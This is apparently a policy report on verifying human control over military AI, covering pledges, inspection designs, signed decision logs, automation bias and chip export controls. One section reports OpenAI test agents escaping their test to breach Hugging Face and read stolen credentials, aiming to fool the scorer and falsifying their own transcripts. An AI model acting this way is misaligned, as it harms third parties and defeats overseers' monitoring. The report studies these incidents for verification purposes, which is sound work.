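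The American wording has kept changing. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a defence law for the 2025 fiscal year that requires "positive human actions in execution" of the president's nuclear decisions but leaves out the actions that inform them. In May 2026 the Trump administration restored that part, promising a human in the loop for both informing and executing the decisions "in all cases". China's arms control white paper of November 2025 says that humans should bear "ultimate responsibility" and that the relevant weapons should be under human control. Responsibility is a weaker condition than control, because a government can hold a general responsible for a decision he never saw.

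Bessent described the newest understanding in a television interview on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A coastal missile battery that fires one missile at one ship would fall under the first version but probably not the second. Both versions cover more than nuclear weapons. However, they require only human involvement, which a colonel could provide by signing whatever the software proposes, while the 2024 statement required human control.

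China's account is different. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure it always stays under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. The report is short, so the omission does not show that Bessent was wrong, but it does mention something else the two sides agreed on, an action plan for their relations. In 2024, by contrast, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a sentence on nuclear weapons that matched the American one almost word for word. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

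None of these promises includes a way to check it. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers about putting the principle into practice. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, neither side had explained how their understanding would work.

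American military usage distinguishes a human "in the loop", who must select and authorise each target, from one "on the loop", who can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. Bessent's word "involved" could cover either. Russia objects to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them clearly. This argument suits a government that wants few constraints, but it is correct, and inspectors would face the same problem.

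### Tracing where the order to fire can come from

One approach is to inspect the weapon before anyone uses it. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes a way to check that AI cannot control a particular function, such as firing. Mittelsteadt argues that inspectors need not read all of a weapon's software, because a drone or a missile battery consists of many subsystems and only a few of them take part in firing. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need to read all of it, because an AI program that controlled the trigger might be hidden anywhere. No government is likely to allow that, and the inspectors might not understand what they read.

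Applied to the coastal missile battery in this report's example, the method would work roughly like this:

1. The two governments agree that a human must control firing, and they agree which components carry it out.
2. Those components become a "verification zone", where inspectors may examine the code and the wiring. Everything else, including the operating system, can stay secret in "quarantine zones". Inspectors assume that the quarantine zones contain AI, whether they do or not.
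3. The inspectors trace every route by which an instruction can reach the firing components. If a firing instruction could start in a quarantine zone, they can't certify the battery.
4. If the battery's designers want to pass some information across the boundary, they put a checkpoint there. This is a short program that accepts only certain messages from certain senders.

The photograph-analysis model, for instance, could send a ship's coordinates through the checkpoint, but the checkpoint would block an instruction to fire unless it came from the officer's console. Mittelsteadt calls this mixed arrangement a "centaur checkpoint". Inspectors have much less to read because all instructions must pass through one short program.

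The battery's owner could change the software after the inspectors left. Mittelsteadt suggests the inspectors keep a hash of the approved code and check the installed code against it on later visits. They might also attach a monitor that picks up the faint radio waves computers give off when they run, since a different program should produce a different pattern. He says both ideas need more research to show whether they are practical.

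Mittelsteadt also describes a quicker check, in which inspectors look for AI chips among the firing components. If they find none, and no wire connects those components to the rest of the weapon, AI probably does not control the firing. But ordinary processors can also run AI programs, though more slowly, and they may be good enough for a small drone.

Engineers would have to redesign many existing weapons because their subsystems are too closely connected to separate into zones. A checkpoint could also slow a weapon down. A government that showed inspectors the code guarding the trigger would also help a rival look for flaws in it. Mittelsteadt accepts that states would have to give up some cybersecurity and expects them to introduce the changes gradually, as they build new systems.

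Even so, this is the most promising method for checking a claim about command, because it resembles what worked in earlier treaties. Like the SALT II rule on Soviet tankers, it is based on what a machine can do. Such an inspection would have caught the ministry's direct connection between its model and the missile battery, if the inspectors had visited that battery and the ministry had not reconnected the two afterwards.

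The inspectors would establish that an order to fire has to come from the officer's console, but not who sits at the console or whether that person thinks before pressing the button. With a centaur checkpoint, the model could choose every target, leaving the officer only to approve or reject its choices.

### A signed order, from the card to the inquiry

Another approach is to keep evidence of each decision. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes this for a treaty banning weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Each state would record what its operators saw and what commands they gave whenever they used a remotely controlled weapon. The state would keep these records itself but seal them cryptographically, so that any later changes could be detected. If an autonomous weapon appeared to have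 carried out an attack, an international body could ask the state for the record.

This delays disclosure until there is a specific reason for it, and most records would stay secret permanently. Here is how such a record might be created if the colonel ordered the missile battery to fire.

**Identity.** The ministry checks who the colonel is and enters her in a register of officers who may give such orders.

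The approver receives a smart card holding a private key, a long secret number that never leaves the card. The register lists the matching public key, which anyone may know.

Suppose an operator's console displays an order to fire at target 417. To approve it, she inserts her card, which holds a private key, and types a PIN. The card combines the key with a hash of the order to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that this key signed exactly this text, and changing 417 to 418 would make the check fail.

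**Time stamp.** An independent server adds the time and its own signature. This proves that the order existed by 03:12, but she might have signed it days earlier. To rule that out, the order can include a public random number issued at 03:11, which nobody could have known before then. The audit designed by Karamuk and colleagues uses the same kind of number to choose its sample.

**Sealed log.** The console adds the order to a log in which each entry is tied to the one before it:

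new seal = hash(previous seal, new entry)

If somebody later alters entry 40, its seal and every later seal will no longer match. The ministry sends its latest seal to an international body at the same hour each day. It should do this even on days without orders, since otherwise a rival could tell from the timing when the battery was busy. It should also add a secret random number to each entry. An order to fire is short and follows a standard form, so without the random number a rival could hash every likely order and see which one produced the seal.

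Suppose the missile sinks a ferry. The ministry reveals the entry for that order, the random number, and the hashes that connect the entry to the seal it deposited that day. Investigators repeat the calculation. If the result matches the deposited seal, the entry is the one the ministry recorded at the time.

The investigators could then answer some of their questions much better than others.

| Question | What the record shows |
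|---|---|
| Did this key sign this order? | Yes, unless someone copied the key |
| When? | Between 03:11 and 03:12 |
| Has anyone altered the entry since? | Not since the ministry deposited the seal |
| Who used the card? | Someone who had the card and the PIN |
| Did she have the authority? | The ministry had registered her, but a general may have relieved her by telephone at midnight |
| What did she know? | A sealed copy of her screen would show what was on it, but not what she read or whether it was true |
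| How long did she think about it? | At most a minute about the final text, though she may have been following the ship for hours |
| Could she have refused? | Nothing |

Engineers can narrow some of these gaps. A fingerprint reader would make it harder for the colonel to lend her card to a sergeant, and a camera could show who was in the room. If a hostile program can make the console display one order while the card signs another, a small screen on the card reader can show her what she is about to sign. These additions give the inspectors better evidence that a particular person performed a particular action, but they would not show whether she was free to do otherwise.

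The log might also be incomplete. A battery that could fire without a signed order would leave no entry to disclose. Mittelsteadt's checkpoint would help if it blocked any order to fire that lacked a valid signature. Investigators could then compare the log with the stock of missiles. If 12 missiles are gone and the log contains 11 orders, the ministry would have to account for the other missile. Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of bookkeeping. It would work well for missiles, which are large and easy to count, but badly for a cyberattack, which uses up nothing that an inspector can count.

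The ministry could also refuse to open the log after the ferry sank. The refusal would not prove guilt, because the entry might reveal where the battery was or how its radar worked. Saddam Hussein's refusal to give inspectors free access to his palaces did not prove guilt either.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Even if all of this works and investigators know that the colonel herself signed the order after looking at her screen, whether she made the decision depends on how she treated the software's recommendation. Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept a machine's advice even though other available information contradicts it, or overlook a problem because the machine did not point it out.

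In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, its users noticed it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, the students followed it about two thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were always reliable. The students were not pilots and their mistakes did no harm, so real crews might be more careful.

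Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to the colonel's in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants could receive a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and change their answer. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be and measured how often participants switched.

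The results depended on how much participants knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on people's confidence in their own ability, the difficulty of the task and how the adviser was described. An inspector therefore can't apply one rate of automation bias to every ministry. The study is also limited as evidence about officers, because the participants were members of the public classifying pictures in a survey, with no lives at stake.

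Expertise helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but not always enough. In a German study published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 percent and about 46 percent. The radiologists were doing a familiar kind of work, but their mistakes in the experiment could not harm a patient.

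Researchers have found a similar effect with chatbots. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. That group scored about 73 percent, against 85 percent for the others, although all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to judge a chatbot's answers critically. The trial was small and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but this may not solve the problem, because people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one.

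The experiments show that a sincere human approval can add little to the machine's recommendation. Suppose the ministry's software submits 400 requests in a month and eight of them, or 2 percent, are bad. If the colonel catches 46 percent of the bad ones, like the experienced radiologists, she will sign about four of them. Those signatures would be as valid as the rest, and she would honestly tell an inspector that she had considered each request.

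Time pressure probably makes this worse. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders in a war could come to rely on machine recommendations. He said China's army wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its opponents. An army that values AI for its speed will be reluctant to let an officer spend several minutes on each recommendation.

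### Decision times, refusals and planted tests

Someone who favours approval records could answer that a log can hold much more than signatures, such as how long officers took and how often they refused. They could add that inspectors could plant bad requests, as in the example of the two ministries.

Decision times can at least expose an impossible workload. If one officer approves 600 strikes in a ten-hour shift, she has on average at most a minute for each. The ministry can't hide this by making the software wait before each signature, because the number of approvals per shift stays the same. It would have to spread the approvals over more officers or more cards. A quick decision may still be a good one, since an officer defending a ship against an incoming missile has only seconds. A long pause in the log might mean that the officer was thinking or that she was away from her desk.

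The refusal rate is harder to interpret. If w is the share of requests that are bad, c the share of bad requests that the officer catches, and f the share of good requests that she refuses by mistake, then

refusal rate = w × c + (1 − w) × f

The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether officers are paying attention. Suppose again that 2 percent of requests are bad. An attentive officer who catches 90 percent of them and never refuses a good one has a refusal rate of 1.8 percent. An officer who ignores the screen and refuses 1.8 percent of requests at random has the same rate, but she approves nearly every bad request. A ministry that knew inspectors were looking at refusals could set its officers a refusal quota. A falling rate is ambiguous too, because the officers may have stopped paying attention or the software may have improved.

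To tell the two officers apart, an inspector needs to know which requests were bad, which is possible if inspectors plant some bad requests themselves. Airports similarly insert images of guns into X-rays of ordinary luggage to see whether screeners notice. An officer who catches only 90 percent of bad requests would still catch 29 in a row with a probability of about 0.05, so inspectors would need about 29 successes without a failure to be reasonably confident that she catches more than 90 percent. With 20 officers, they would need about 580 planted cases to say the same about each of them.

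Planted cases can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Experiments on visual search have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. If genuine errors are very rare and inspectors plant one case in every 15, the colonel will be more alert than she would be without the tests, so her results will overstate her ordinary performance. This is a reason to continue the tests permanently as a safety measure, but it makes the results weaker evidence about weapons that the inspectors don't test.

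A ministry would have other ways to look good. It could put its most independent officers in the units open to inspection. It could also let them refuse bad requests in peacetime, then order them to comply when a war begins. The tests would accurately show how the unit worked that day, which is all that inspectors can observe.

Tests on live weapons are also dangerous. If the colonel approves a planted request, something has to stop the missile, and that extra safeguard might reveal the test. Testing nuclear warning systems is riskier still. In November 1979, data from a test scenario reached the live screens of the American warning system and looked like a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no sign of an attack, but no government is likely to let a rival insert such signals on purpose.

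### Why nuclear forces are the hardest case

The strongest written promises concern nuclear weapons, where records of approval would be least useful. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a log of human decisions to use one would be empty. Exercises would add some entries, but the officers taking part usually know they are in an exercise.

A complete record would also have to cover very many systems. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them. He saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal decision procedures. He worried more about AI in the surrounding intelligence work, because it could influence a president's view of a crisis without the president knowing. A signature on the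 final order would not reveal that influence. He recommends that American officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Those disclosures would be useful to a president, but the White House seems much more likely to demand them than to share them with Beijing.

Governments would probably guard their command channels and response times even more closely for nuclear forces than for other forces, because in some scenarios a leader would have only minutes to decide whether to launch before enemy missiles arrived. If inspectors required a checkpoint that blocked every order without a valid signature, an enemy who found a flaw in it might block a genuine order. A government that relies on the threat of retaliation could not easily accept that risk, even if it intended to keep a human in charge.

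The missile battery is a more realistic place to start. Its commanders could disclose one sealed entry after an accident without endangering the country's survival, and inspectors could examine its firing circuit without learning much about the rest of the armed forces. But the governments would first have to agree that their promise covers a single battery, and it is unclear whether Bessent's phrase "major military operation" includes one.

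## The operating record: chip export checks and AI activity logs

The United States already licenses advanced AI chips for particular users and uses, and AI companies record much of what their systems do. Both practices offer practical evidence that the design studies lack, although neither was set up to verify a treaty. Smugglers have tried to get around the licences, and in 2026 investigators relied on company records to explain several break-ins by AI systems.

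### Licensing a user and a use

An export licence permits a particular sale of controlled goods. The exporter tells the government who will finally receive the goods (the end user) and what that user will do with them (the end use). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, can refuse the licence or attach conditions. A buyer who later passes the goods on or uses them in a forbidden way may break US law even though the goods are abroad.

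Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to send Nvidia's H200 chip to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and less powerful chips, if the exporter meets certain conditions. Suppose an exporter wants to sell 2,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. These are some of the conditions it would have to meet, with the source of the evidence for each.

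| Condition | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| The chips perform as stated | An independent US laboratory, which tests a sample it has chosen itself |
| China and Macau get at most half as many as US customers | The exporter's shipping figures |
| The sale breaks no ban on military or other forbidden uses and users | The exporter's certificate |
| The cloud company screens its customers and keeps out unauthorised remote users | The company's description of its own procedures |
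| BIS knows which remote users are based in, or owned from, China, Russia and six other places | A list from the exporter |

The laboratory can settle the first point by measurement. The last three concern people and purposes, and the evidence for them starts with a statement from the seller or the buyer. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of these certificates by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It can compare the names with its own lists and with intelligence, but a newly founded company may not appear in either. The conditions have also had little testing because China has ordered few H200s, according to Bessent's remarks in The Straits Times.

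### Finding a chip where it should be

BIS can investigate a buyer before granting a licence, or inspect the goods on site after they arrive. During an inspection, an official compares serial numbers with the paperwork and asks how the buyer uses the equipment. BIS completes somewhat more than a thousand of these end-use checks in a typical year, but they cover everything it controls, from aircraft parts to chemicals. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that one officer was responsible for South-East Asia and Australia.

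In some countries, including China, officials can make these visits only if the host government cooperates. Under a policy from October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on a public list of companies it could not verify. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to a list with much harsher restrictions. This puts pressure on governments to let officials in. But a company may suffer for a delay it did not cause, so being on the first list is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

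Software could check a chip's location more often. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light,

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so he can't make a chip look nearer than it is. He could still cheat if he copied the chip's secret key and answered from a computer close to the server. Nvidia developed software of this kind in late 2025 and made it optional for customers.

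Suppose an inspector finds all 2,000 H200s in the declared building in Shanghai. She has learned that nobody had moved them by that day, but almost nothing about whether the cloud company rents them to the army, because she would expect to find them there either way. She might learn more by talking to the staff or looking at the customer accounts.

If 500 chips were missing, she would have strong evidence of a breach but wouldn't know its purpose. The chips might be at a weapons laboratory or at a start-up that wanted cheap computing. The licence doesn't require her to find out which, because moving the chips without permission is forbidden in either case. IAEA inspectors are in the same position when nuclear material is missing.

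### How chips went missing

Courts have confirmed that diversion happens. In 2025 a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a case over illegally exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said that others in the same network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. In a separate Florida case, prosecutors said that a group had sent about 400 older A100 chips to China through a front company posing as an estate agency.

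In a third case, in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to an American server maker with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. The prosecutors allege that the group set out dummy servers in a warehouse to show auditors after the real ones had left. If that is true, the auditors could have counted the right number of boxes with the right labels. An inspector can guard against this by switching on a random sample of servers and having each chip sign a fresh message, which a dummy could not do.

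Nobody knows how many chips have gone missing. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled to China in 2024, a range so wide that it mainly shows how little the official checks reveal. In November 2026 Donald Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected, but not proven, to have illegally transferred Nvidia chips to China. Business Today reported that this was the third time that year he had authorised such action.

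### Renting a chip without moving it

A company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent time on one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Data centers in those countries could sell computing to Chinese customers while keeping every chip in their own buildings, so an end-use check would have found nothing missing.

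In November 2026 the US government extended its controls to this practice. BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get round existing restrictions. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in, or ultimately owned from, China or another country on the US arms-embargo list. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centers already providing this much computing to such companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

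"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it nearly 16,000 units. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s or H200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

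If the tenant were a Chinese company, its 3,000 rented chips would be four times the threshold, which is 750 chips at the speed assumed for the example data center. Running at 40 percent of full speed, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach the cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The threshold is therefore strict enough to prevent a very large training run at one site, but a tenant within it could run 75 copies of the ten-chip targeting software at once.

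Several data centers count as one if they share work and data as a unified whole. An inspector can't determine this by counting chips, because it depends on how the connections between the data centers are used. The rule also applies when a data center changes how it uses chips it already has. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data center needs a new authorisation for those chips if it starts giving a covered customer more computing than the threshold allows. Checking serial numbers wouldn't reveal this change, because the chips are the same.

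BIS therefore relies on evidence about customers. Exporters must ask a foreign data center whether covered companies directly or indirectly own or control its customers, and must keep the records. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so an exporter can't just avoid asking. If the data center refuses to answer or can't, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign, but a convincing false answer would not raise one. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use, which would help BIS find unexplained hardware but would not identify the data centers' customers.

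The rule makes one exception based on purpose. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a data center needs no licence for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to customers, but it must report that it is using the exception. Sensors might be able to distinguish a recommender from the training of a large language model, but they could not show whether the customer used its recommendations to sell shoes or to spread propaganda.

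BIS now says its rules have banned this kind of renting since October 2023, which contradicts its own earlier advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, because the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the user. An inspector with a perfect record of a data center in Malaysia renting 3,000 chips to a Chinese company in 2024 would still need a lawyer to say whether the rental was allowed.

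### Alerts before the Hugging Face breach

The activity records of AI companies contain far more detail than a customer list. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software, and had meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another.

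OpenAI describes several occasions in its technical report when its staff saw signs of trouble.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert that something was probing the internal network | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after an internal software server failed | Found that agents had gained administrator powers, took the server offline and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
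| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity by internal accounts | Investigated, then stopped the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | Contacted Hugging Face and compared records |

In June, the monitoring produced an alert and somebody read it. The responders found that agents were using the server as an improvised message board. But the managers responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of this, and by 8 July agents had built a new message board. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

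OpenAI also did not recognise its own agents when Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The link emerged on 20 July, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's server. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing Hugging Face's record of the attack with OpenAI's record of agents with unexplained credentials.

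### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

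The researchers worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the average were two million, one person reading 15,000 words an hour would need about 65 working years to read them all. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which sometimes made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for a while. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had used the same model as the agents that did the reading.

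The researchers had two separate records, so they could test for completeness by comparing them, which an inspector with a single declaration cannot do. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. If 5 percent of messages had come from agents missing from the transcripts, the sample would have had a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one such message. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity and contained a little over 90 percent of the activity itself. The method could not detect agents that had communicated only outside the board, although other searches suggested that there was little such traffic.

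The agents had also tampered with the record. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, an agent made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. The cases researchers found were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden ones. By 19 July agents had administrator powers over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI made its copy a day later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The agents falsified logs against the wishes of the company that owned them, a risk that discussions of treaty logs usually miss because they assume only the inspected party might do so.

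Still, the reconstruction was a considerable success. Within about six weeks of the attack, outsiders had worked out who did what in enough detail to follow individual agents through it. They did this largely by tracing messages on the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

### Who had authorised the attack

OpenAI had authorised the agents to carry out some attacks, and an ordinary ExploitGym log is full of them, so finding attacks in a log doesn't show that an agent broke its instructions. Wijk and colleagues established that the agents had done so by comparing their actions with those instructions, which told each agent to use a specific flaw in a specific target. Hugging Face was not a target, and many agents had noted in their reasoning that attacking it was outside their task before they joined the attack.

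The message board also contained what looked like a chain of command. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and some recipients passed parts of the work on. The agents had conventions for putting a task on hold, vetoing it or naming its owner. The coordinating agent had some power in practice but no recognised authority. An inspector with only the messages might have mistaken its assignments for properly approved orders.

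One of the researchers' AI assistants came close to making that mistake. An agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to some of Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The assistant suggested that this might be less worrying because the agent had obtained approval "from the board". But the board consisted of other agents, none of which had the authority to approve anything at Hugging Face. An approval record is useful only if the inspector can verify separately that the approver had authority.

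The transcripts gave better evidence of purpose than most inspectors can expect to get. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' chains of thought and judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and were less interested in stealing the answers. Hugging Face's team had reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its logs, but those actions would look much the same for either aim. No comparable record exists of what the colonel thinks before she signs. Even for AI agents, this kind of evidence may not stay reliable. These agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not look at their reasoning, and agents that expected inspectors to read it might write something different.

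OpenAI decided which dates and questions the researchers could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers did not examine the earlier message boards in May or the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. They said they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. A defence ministry would probably give an inspector from a rival government narrower powers than the researchers had, although the inspector would probably want wider ones.

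### Two slower discoveries

Axios reported that after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations, beginning in April, in cybersecurity tests it had set up incorrectly. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August.

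| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew or said so | What decides whether the act was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI made the link on 20 July | The instructions for each test |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Which systems the tests were meant to target |
| Medicare files | June | OpenAI learned of it in August | Who had permission to read the files |

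The last column matters most in the Medicare case. Agents routinely open files, and the log entry for a public file could look just like the entry for a private one. To recognise the breach, someone had to know that these files were not public, which depends on the access rules of the organisation that holds them. In Anthropic's tests, an attack on a practice system and an attack on a real company could likewise consist of the same steps. A mistake in a test's configuration can also put a real system within reach although nobody meant to authorise an attack on it. An inspector would then have to ask the test's designers what they had intended.

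The delays also matter for a treaty. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face well within the month that the IAEA allows for detecting a loss of separated plutonium, but the attack had already been over for a week. The company did not learn of the Medicare incident until August, and the earliest of Anthropic's breaches was more than three months old when it became public. Logs can preserve evidence for years, but they can help stop an incident only if someone with the authority to intervene reads them while it is still under way.

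### Incidents nobody has found

We can't tell from these cases how often logs reveal unauthorised acts, because the list omits any act that left no trace or whose trace nobody read. Three known cases suggest about six in total if companies find half of all such incidents, and about 30 if they find a tenth, but nobody knows the right fraction. OpenAI has since searched the records of millions of past runs, and its searches have become better at finding this behaviour because it now knows what to look for. That should uncover more incidents like the Hugging Face breach, but perhaps not incidents of a kind nobody has imagined yet. The known diversion cases are similarly biased towards smugglers who got caught.

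Hugging Face also had its own logs and a reason to publish what it found. In the example data center, if the system administrator used the ministry's chips to search photographs for targets, no outside company would notice an intrusion. The rival's inspectors would have only the ministry's log and would have to ask the ministry what it had authorised.

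## Testimony, documents and resident inspectors

Inspectors learn what a ministry authorised from testimony or documents. Either may mislead them, but an officer knows whether she gave an order, and a written order may state its purpose, which no sensor can measure. The IAEA has relied heavily on such evidence in Iran, which says its nuclear programme is peaceful. The agency concluded that Iran had also carried out coordinated work relevant to a nuclear bomb until 2003.

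### From uranium accounts to weapons work

The agency's first findings against Iran came from ordinary safeguards. In 2003 and 2004 it confirmed that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in experiments going back to around 1980. Iran then filed reports on the material and let inspectors verify it. In 2005 the agency learned of a different kind of evidence, more than a thousand pages of documents from a member state. The letters, reports, slides and engineering drawings described a project to process uranium, tests of high explosives, and a redesign of the nose of Iran's Shahab 3 missile to hold a new payload.

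The IAEA (2011) compared these papers with evidence from elsewhere. Iran had an answer to most of it.

| Evidence | What it suggested | Iran's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The uranium project was meant to supply the missile's new warhead | The documents were forged |
| Procurement records | People linked to the weapons work tried to buy equipment such as high-speed cameras, which are useful in explosives tests | One camera enquiry was for conventional use, and Iran never bought the camera |
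| Interview with a member of a nuclear smuggling network | The network had given Iran information on bomb design | Iran had received a paper on making uranium metal parts but had not asked for it |
| Meeting with a foreign explosives expert | He had worked in Iran from about 1996 and knew how to set off a bomb's explosives evenly | He came to help make tiny industrial diamonds |

Member states also told the agency that Mohsen Fakhrizadeh had run the work under the name AMAD Plan, and that senior officials had stopped it with a "halt order" in late 2003. Inspectors rarely get such direct evidence about who could start and stop a programme. After the order, staff stayed to write up their results, and the equipment and workplaces were then cleaned or disposed of. Iran denied that the AMAD Plan had existed, although in 2015 it confirmed much of what the agency knew about the organisations involved.

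In 2011 the IAEA thought some of the work might still be going on. Its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) described a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and some uncoordinated activities afterwards, with no credible signs of any after 2009. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills.

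Material accounting contributed almost nothing to this conclusion. In August 2011 inspectors measured uranium metal and waste at an Iranian laboratory and found 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg the operator had declared. The agency later decided the discrepancy was within the measurement uncertainty. It also decided that any uranium the AMAD Plan might have had would fall within that uncertainty, so Iran could have run the whole effort without a detectable shortage.

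The argument continued after the 2015 wording. According to a translation by MEMRI, a group that monitors Middle Eastern media, Abbas Araghchi, then Iran's deputy foreign minister, said the agency had reduced all the claims to scientific studies. He did not mention the coordinated effort. The Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* objected that the agency had merely repeated its 2011 evidence on most issues. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the same American group, contradicts the agency by describing the work after 2003 as smaller but still coordinated.

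### Whether the documents were real

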